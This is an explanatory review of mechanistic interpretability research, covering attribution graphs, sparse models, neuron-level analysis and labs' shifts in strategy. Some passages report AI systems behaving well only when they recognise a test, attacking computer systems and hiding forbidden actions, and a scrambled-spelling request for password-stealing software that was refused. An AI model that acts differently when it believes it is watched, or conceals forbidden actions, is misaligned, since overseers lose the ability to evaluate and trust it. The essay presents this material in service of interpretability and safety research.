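The organisers tried two simple methods, neither of which used a causal mechanism, on one 8-billion-parameter model. Guessing would be right half the time. A probe on the model's activations was right up to 58 per cent of the time, and a classifier based on the model's confidence while reasoning was right up to 69 per cent of the time. Confidence did better here, unlike in many of the comparisons by Huang and colleagues, but the margins of error were 7.5 and 10 percentage points, so the difference could be due to chance.

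According to its website, the AIMO Interpretability Challenge set a deadline of 25 October 2026 for entries and scheduled its workshop for 11 December. The organisers planned to publish the final leaderboard on 1 December, but no results appear to be public as of 5 December. The rules allow entrants to use token probabilities and other outputs as well as activations, so a winning entry may not involve a causal graph. The most informative result for causal interpretability would be a comparison between the best entries that use mechanisms and the best that don't.

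*Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) observes that most successful mechanistic explanations come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs. It studies the harder case of agents, which are models that carry out long sequences of actions. An agent's failure can build up over many steps, and the computation behind it may be spread across many components and tokens. Nobody has yet shown that a mechanism recovered from short prompts predicts such failures.

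## How close is anyone to a complete graph of a large model, and is one needed?

Nobody has a complete causal graph of a large language model. Most circuits described so far cover one narrow task that a researcher chose in advance. In March 2025 the AI company Anthropic published a more general method, the attribution graph, which traces how a model arrives at its next token on any prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

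### How to build an attribution graph

A sparse autoencoder rebuilds an activation from itself, so it describes what a layer contains but not what the layer computes. Ameisen and colleagues instead trained a cross-layer transcoder, which reads the residual stream at each layer and predicts what the MLPs will add to it. Its units, called features, resemble the latents of a sparse autoencoder. A feature reads from one layer but can write to that layer and all later ones, so the predicted output of the MLP at layer *l* is

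Σ *D*(*k*, *l*) · *a*(*k*)

where the sum runs over the layers *k* from 1 to *l*, *a*(*k*) lists the feature activations at layer *k*, and *D*(*k*, *l*) holds the trained weights from layer *k* to layer *l*. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token.

Putting the features in place of the MLPs gives a replacement model. To build a graph for one prompt, the researchers then take four steps:

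1. They run the original model on the prompt, record how much each attention head attends to each token, and hold these attention patterns fixed.
2. Wherever the features fail to reproduce an MLP's output, they add an error node equal to the difference. The replacement model then gives exactly the original output on this prompt.
3. They calculate the direct effect of every active feature, input token and error node on every later feature and on the output.
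4. They prune the graph, keeping the nodes and arrows with the most influence on the output.

Fixing the attention patterns makes the effects between features linear, so the total input to a feature is a sum of activations, each multiplied by a weight. In an invented example, a feature that promotes the word "Austin" receives three inputs. A feature for Texas with activation 4 and weight 0.5 adds 2.0, a feature for naming a capital with activation 3 and weight 0.4 adds 1.2, and an error node, which represents the unexplained part, adds 0.3. The total is 3.5, of which the Texas feature supplies 57 per cent and the error node 9 per cent.

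Lindsey and colleagues found this kind of structure on the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Dallas features activated Texas features, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". A shortcut also led from Dallas to "Austin" without the Texas step. The graph describes the replacement model, so they tested it by intervening on Claude itself. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, Claude answered "Sacramento".

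### How much of the computation the graphs capture

The error nodes guarantee the exact match in step 2, so the match is not evidence for a graph. Without these nodes, the best replacement for an 18-layer research model predicted the same next token as the original on 50 per cent of a varied set of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues left out prompts that the original model got wrong or answered with more than 80 per cent confidence, so the figure would differ on ordinary text.

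They also give each graph two scores. The completeness score is the share of input to important nodes that does not come from error nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt. One example graph scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. The replacement score is lower because gaps compound along a path. If a fifth of the input is unexplained at each of three successive steps, only 0.8³, or 51 per cent, of the influence can be traced back to the start.

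Pruning removes more. By default it cuts the number of nodes about tenfold and the behaviour explained by about 20 per cent. For one prompt that asks the model to complete an acronym, the researchers compared four levels of pruning, counting pruned nodes as unexplained:

| Nodes kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (default) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

A graph simple enough to read at a glance therefore omits much of the computation, even for a single short prompt.

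The remaining graphs are only partly faithful to the original model. When the researchers deleted features from the original, the sizes of the effects on later features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence the graphs predicted. When they made the same changes in the original and the replacement model, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical directions. The discrepancies grew with each further layer.

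The transcoder can also reproduce the right output through the wrong structure. Because a feature can write directly to much later layers, training can turn a long chain of steps into several short paths. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this in a toy network whose true circuit is known, and finds that common sparsity penalties can encourage it. If this happened with the Dallas prompt, the graph might show Dallas leading straight to Austin and wrongly imply that changing the Texas step would make no difference. The evidence from real language models is preliminary, but different kinds of transcoder sometimes give sharply different circuits for the same behaviour.

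Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published successes from that quarter, and say that even in these cases they found only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath describe later replications and extensions of the method by researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and the interpretability company Goodfire.

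### Why a graph for one prompt is not a graph of the model

An attribution graph takes its attention patterns and error nodes from one prompt. On another prompt, the heads attend to different tokens, so the weights between features also change. Like a tangent to a curve, the graph is accurate for the original prompt but can be badly wrong for prompts that differ more from it.

The graph also cannot explain the attention patterns, because they are held fixed. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude predicts "Sally". The graph shows that this came from the earlier "Sally", but not that the model attended to it because the word before it was also "Aunt". When Claude picks option B as the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces "B" to a feature for the correct option, but doesn't show how the model identified that option as correct.

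Another problem is that a model can do the same thing with different features on different prompts. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them, only features that each covered some of the contexts. Larger transcoders had more specific features. The researchers group related features by hand to make a graph readable, but the right grouping for one prompt may not suit another.

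The replacement model does have weights that are the same for every prompt, and in principle these could give a graph of the whole model. The researchers found most of them hard to understand, because many large weights connect features that are rarely active together and so have little effect in practice. They had partial success with addition, but this depended on restricting the graph to a small domain where they could examine every input, the 10,000 prompts with two numbers from 0 to 99. Features for sums such as 6 + 9 and 7 + 8 promote answers ending in 5, and other features narrow down the approximate size of the answer.

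### Training networks with few connections

Researchers can train a network to be easier to read instead of untangling an ordinary one. In November 2025, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to be exactly zero. Each neuron then has few connections, so the graph has fewer arrows to explain. For each of a set of simple tasks, the team deleted as many components as they could while preserving performance. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

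One of these circuits determines whether the model closes quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. One neuron detects that a quotation mark is present, and another has a positive value for double marks and a negative value for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the text. This description includes both the arrows and the rules, unlike those of most automatically discovered circuits.

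Another circuit tracks how deeply nested a list is by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding tokens. This is an unreliable way to count because the average also depends on the number of tokens. Two opening brackets among 40 tokens give 0.05, and so does one among 20. This implies that the model should make mistakes on long lists, and the researchers confirmed that it does. It is a small example of the approach's goal, which is to use recovered mechanisms to predict failures on new inputs.

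Sparse models need roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and the researchers had difficulty scaling them beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping them interpretable. They also tried training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with learned connections between the two, so that the sparse model could help explain the ordinary one. Those results were preliminary. Without such connections, we can't be certain that a graph of a sparse model describes the models people use, which may have learned different algorithms.

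### Splitting the weights into components

Parameter decomposition, which researchers at Apollo Research introduced in early 2025, divides up the weights of an existing network instead of its activations. It looks for a set of components that add up to the original weights, of which only a few are needed on any input, and each of which is simple. For example, consider a layer with two inputs and two outputs:

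| | Weights to first output | Weights to second output |
|---|---|---|
| Original layer | 3, 1 | 1, 3 |
| Component P | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Component Q | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |

P and Q add up to the original. On the input (1, 1), Q contributes nothing and P gives the right output, (4, 4). On (1, −1), P contributes nothing and Q gives (2, −2). If the network only receives multiples of these two inputs, P and Q are a natural pair of mechanisms.

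The components apply to every prompt, which is an advantage over attribution graphs. They must also add up to the network's real weights, so they leave no reconstruction error of the kind sparse autoencoders have. But the best components depend on the inputs. If the layer only receives (1, 0) and (0, 1), both P and Q contribute every time, and a better split has one component for each input. A researcher who decomposes a network on one set of inputs therefore needs a reason to expect the same components to be right for another set. The first experiments used toy models with known mechanisms, where the researchers could check the answer.

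### Reading neurons directly

All these methods assume that neurons are the wrong variables for a causal graph, usually because a single neuron seems to respond to several unrelated things. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata, disputes this. Cammarata works at Goodfire and helped discover some of the examples that originally convinced researchers.

In the image classifier InceptionV1, a feature for cars seemed to spread into neurons for dogs. Researchers took this as evidence of superposition, the packing of many concepts into few neurons. Cammarata now says that no later part of the network recovers the car feature from those neurons, so there was nothing hidden in them. The original network's last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, at least 99 per cent of the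 neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

Cammarata thinks most neurons that look confusing started with one meaning and grew to include related ones. For instance, a neuron that first detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The positive and negative ends of a neuron's range are called its poles. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90 per cent of poles had one main job, another 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent were not yet understood. Cammarata offers all this as a working hypothesis and acknowledges that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation can be and still be included.

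A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports more systematic tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that uses only some of its MLP neurons on each token. Setting the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations to zero on each run raised the model's loss by only 2.9 per cent. AI agents then experimented on individual neurons and wrote short descriptions of them. Using only a description, a second model could predict with 95 per cent accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron. When the neuron was removed, the second model's simulations of its strong activations undid 73 per cent of the damage that the best possible simulation could undo.

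The 95 per cent figure comes from telling activating passages apart from random text, which is easier than telling them apart from passages on a similar subject. Average loss can also change little even when rare abilities are badly damaged. But writing new text is a harder test, and the agents' descriptions could be used to write passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

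Work from Anthropic's fellowship programme suggests the same conclusion. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to the residual stream instead of what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct activates in two contexts that look unrelated, the author of a Gospel and the password-cracking program John the Ripper, but it promotes the name "John" in both. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

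If these results hold up, researchers will have a standard set of variables that comes with the network, and won't need a second model that captures only part of it. They would still need to find the arrows between those variables and the rules they follow. The main tests examine neurons one at a time, and nobody has yet used such descriptions to explain a complex behaviour, such as why a model deceives a user over a long task. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to Goodfire, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that one of the field's original purposes was to anticipate harmful behaviour in new situations. Correctly predicting one neuron's activations on ordinary text does not show what thousands of neurons will do together on an unusual prompt.

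### Three obstacles to a complete graph

The first obstacle is size. Llama-3.1-8B is small by current standards, but it has about 459,000 MLP neurons, with 14,336 in each of its 32 layers. They form about 100 billion pairs of neurons in different layers, not counting attention heads or positions in a text. A person spending one second on each pair would need more than 3,000 years. AI agents can do much of this work, and Goodfire already uses them to describe neurons. But a list of 100 billion correctly labelled connections would be no easier to understand than the weights, so someone would still have to find a much smaller graph that gives the same predictions.

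Finding the smallest such graph is computationally hard. In 2024 Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham proved that many versions of circuit discovery are intractable, even for plain multi-layer perceptrons. For example, finding the smallest circuit that preserves a network's output on a single input is NP-hard, so every known exact method can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network. Many versions remain hard even when one accepts an approximate answer or limits features such as the network's depth.

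These are worst-case results, so trained networks may be easier. Some weaker questions can also be answered quickly. Suppose a network has 1,000 components, and we want a working circuit with at least one component that it can't do without. The network works with all its components and fails with none, so if we delete them one at a time, in any order, some single deletion must turn success into failure. We can find such a deletion in about ten tests by repeatedly halving the part of the list we search. The circuit that remains just before that deletion may still contain many unnecessary components. Practical methods such as attribution patching similarly give up any guarantee of finding the smallest circuit in return for speed.

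The third obstacle is that some behaviour may have no short description. The capitals of the world's countries don't follow a rule, so a complete graph of how a model names them has to contain the list in some form. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though most of those neurons represent related concepts. A shorter graph could state the general procedure for looking up a fact and leave the facts in a table, but it would not predict the model's mistakes about obscure places, because those would depend on the table's contents.

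Skills can have the same problem. Ameisen and colleagues concluded that Claude adds numbers using several overlapping heuristics instead of one coherent procedure. Later work on Llama suggests that some such heuristics belong to a more orderly system. A long explanation may therefore become shorter once researchers recognise the pattern, but nobody knows how much of a language model's behaviour has a shorter explanation.

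### Why two laboratories changed course

On 1 December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had given up the goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) say ambitious work, including their own, had made disappointing progress. Sparse autoencoders still had large approximation errors that showed no sign of going away. When researchers disabled one component, others compensated, so interventions gave misleading results. Models increasingly worked through long conversations and used external tools, which made their algorithms more complicated. Networks designed to be interpretable also didn't seem to be becoming efficient enough for the most capable models.

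The team now starts from a practical problem, tries the simplest methods first and measures progress on a concrete task. Its main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0 per cent, because the model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it did. Without a causal graph of how the model recognises tests, researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction associated with that recognition. When they subtracted the direction from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. The direction worked at least as well as those from sparse autoencoders.

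The team also expected classifiers built from a few sparse autoencoder latents to work better on out-of-distribution inputs than ordinary probes, because people could understand what the classifiers relied on, but this mostly turned out to be false. The result suggests that being understandable is not enough to make a classifier robust, though it doesn't contradict the success of SHIFT, in which a person removed latents related to gender.

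*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes complete reverse-engineering as one bet among several rather than dismissing it. It proposes judging this work, like any other, by whether it helps with real tasks, such as finding a small change to a prompt that changes the model's behaviour in a predicted way. According to Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, Nanda thinks the most ambitious vision of the field is "probably dead".

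Anthropic's team made a similar announcement a year later, on 3 December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team had historically aimed to understand neural networks fully, by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how they interact. Over the previous year it had shifted towards safety work likely to be useful immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards describing what models do at other levels of detail.

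Lindsey's reasons are mostly about urgency. Newer models solve more tasks without writing down their reasoning, and Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, so reading what models write may catch fewer problems. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what the models were representing internally when they did so. Giving a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into ordinary text is proving tractable. Anthropic does this with natural language autoencoders. Like a probe, such a translation can show what information is present but not that the model used it.

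### The case for continuing

Cammarata is more optimistic. If neurons are already the right units, much of the recent disappointment came from studying sparse autoencoders instead of the network itself, which researchers can now study directly with many AI agents running experiments at once. This would avoid the approximation error that DeepMind complained about. But components that compensate for one another and long interactions with tools would be just as much of a problem for a graph made of neurons.

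Some commenters on DeepMind's announcement, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, objected to its reasoning more than to its evidence. One argued that nobody can predict how the most important discoveries will be useful, and that Newton and Darwin would have failed a test that required results within ten years. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small steps. The history of science contains examples of both kinds of progress, so it doesn't settle how a particular laboratory should spend the next few years.

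Joshi and colleagues accept that researchers can judge interpretability by its usefulness. But they point out that success on a test task matters only if it carries over to the situation people care about, and that saying it will carry over is a causal claim. They ask researchers to state what quantity they are estimating, which interventions they are using, and which other explanations would fit the same evidence, but they don't ask for a complete graph.

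They compare the problem to telling apart two iron filings, one magnetised and one not. Looking at the filings or weighing them can't reveal the difference, but a magnet can. Similarly, a researcher can't tell apart two properties that always change together in a dataset, such as sentiment and topic, without finding examples in which only one of them changes.

The test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows why this matters to the pragmatic approach. Subtracting the direction raised the rate of misaligned behaviour to 8 per cent, but it might also have made the model less careful in general, in which case 8 per cent would not be the rate at which the model misbehaves when it believes nobody is testing it. The DeepMind team itself describes ruling out such side effects as a core difficulty. Ruling them out requires at least a small causal graph in which the direction affects behaviour only through the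 model's recognition of tests.

### What a partial graph can support

That graph would have only a few variables, so a partial graph can be enough for a specific question. A claim that a mechanism exists needs evidence only about that mechanism. The Dallas graph, for example, omits most of what Claude computes, but it correctly predicted what would happen when researchers replaced Texas with California.

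A claim that a model lacks a mechanism, or will never behave in a certain way, is much harder to support. Lindsey and colleagues studied how Claude writes rhyming couplets. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before Claude began the second line, and changing those features changed how the line ended. The researchers found such signs of planning in about half of the poems they examined. For the other half, they could not tell from the graph whether Claude did not plan ahead or planned using features that the transcoder had not learned.

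Unusual prompts make this worse, and people most want predictions for those prompts. Ameisen and colleagues tried a request for password-stealing software with scrambled spelling and capitals, which Claude refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from. A researcher who saw those error nodes would at least know not to rely on the graph. However, graphs do not mark where explanations of attention are missing. The graph for the question about the Second World War looked complete, with a clear path to "B", but it left out how Claude had chosen the answer.
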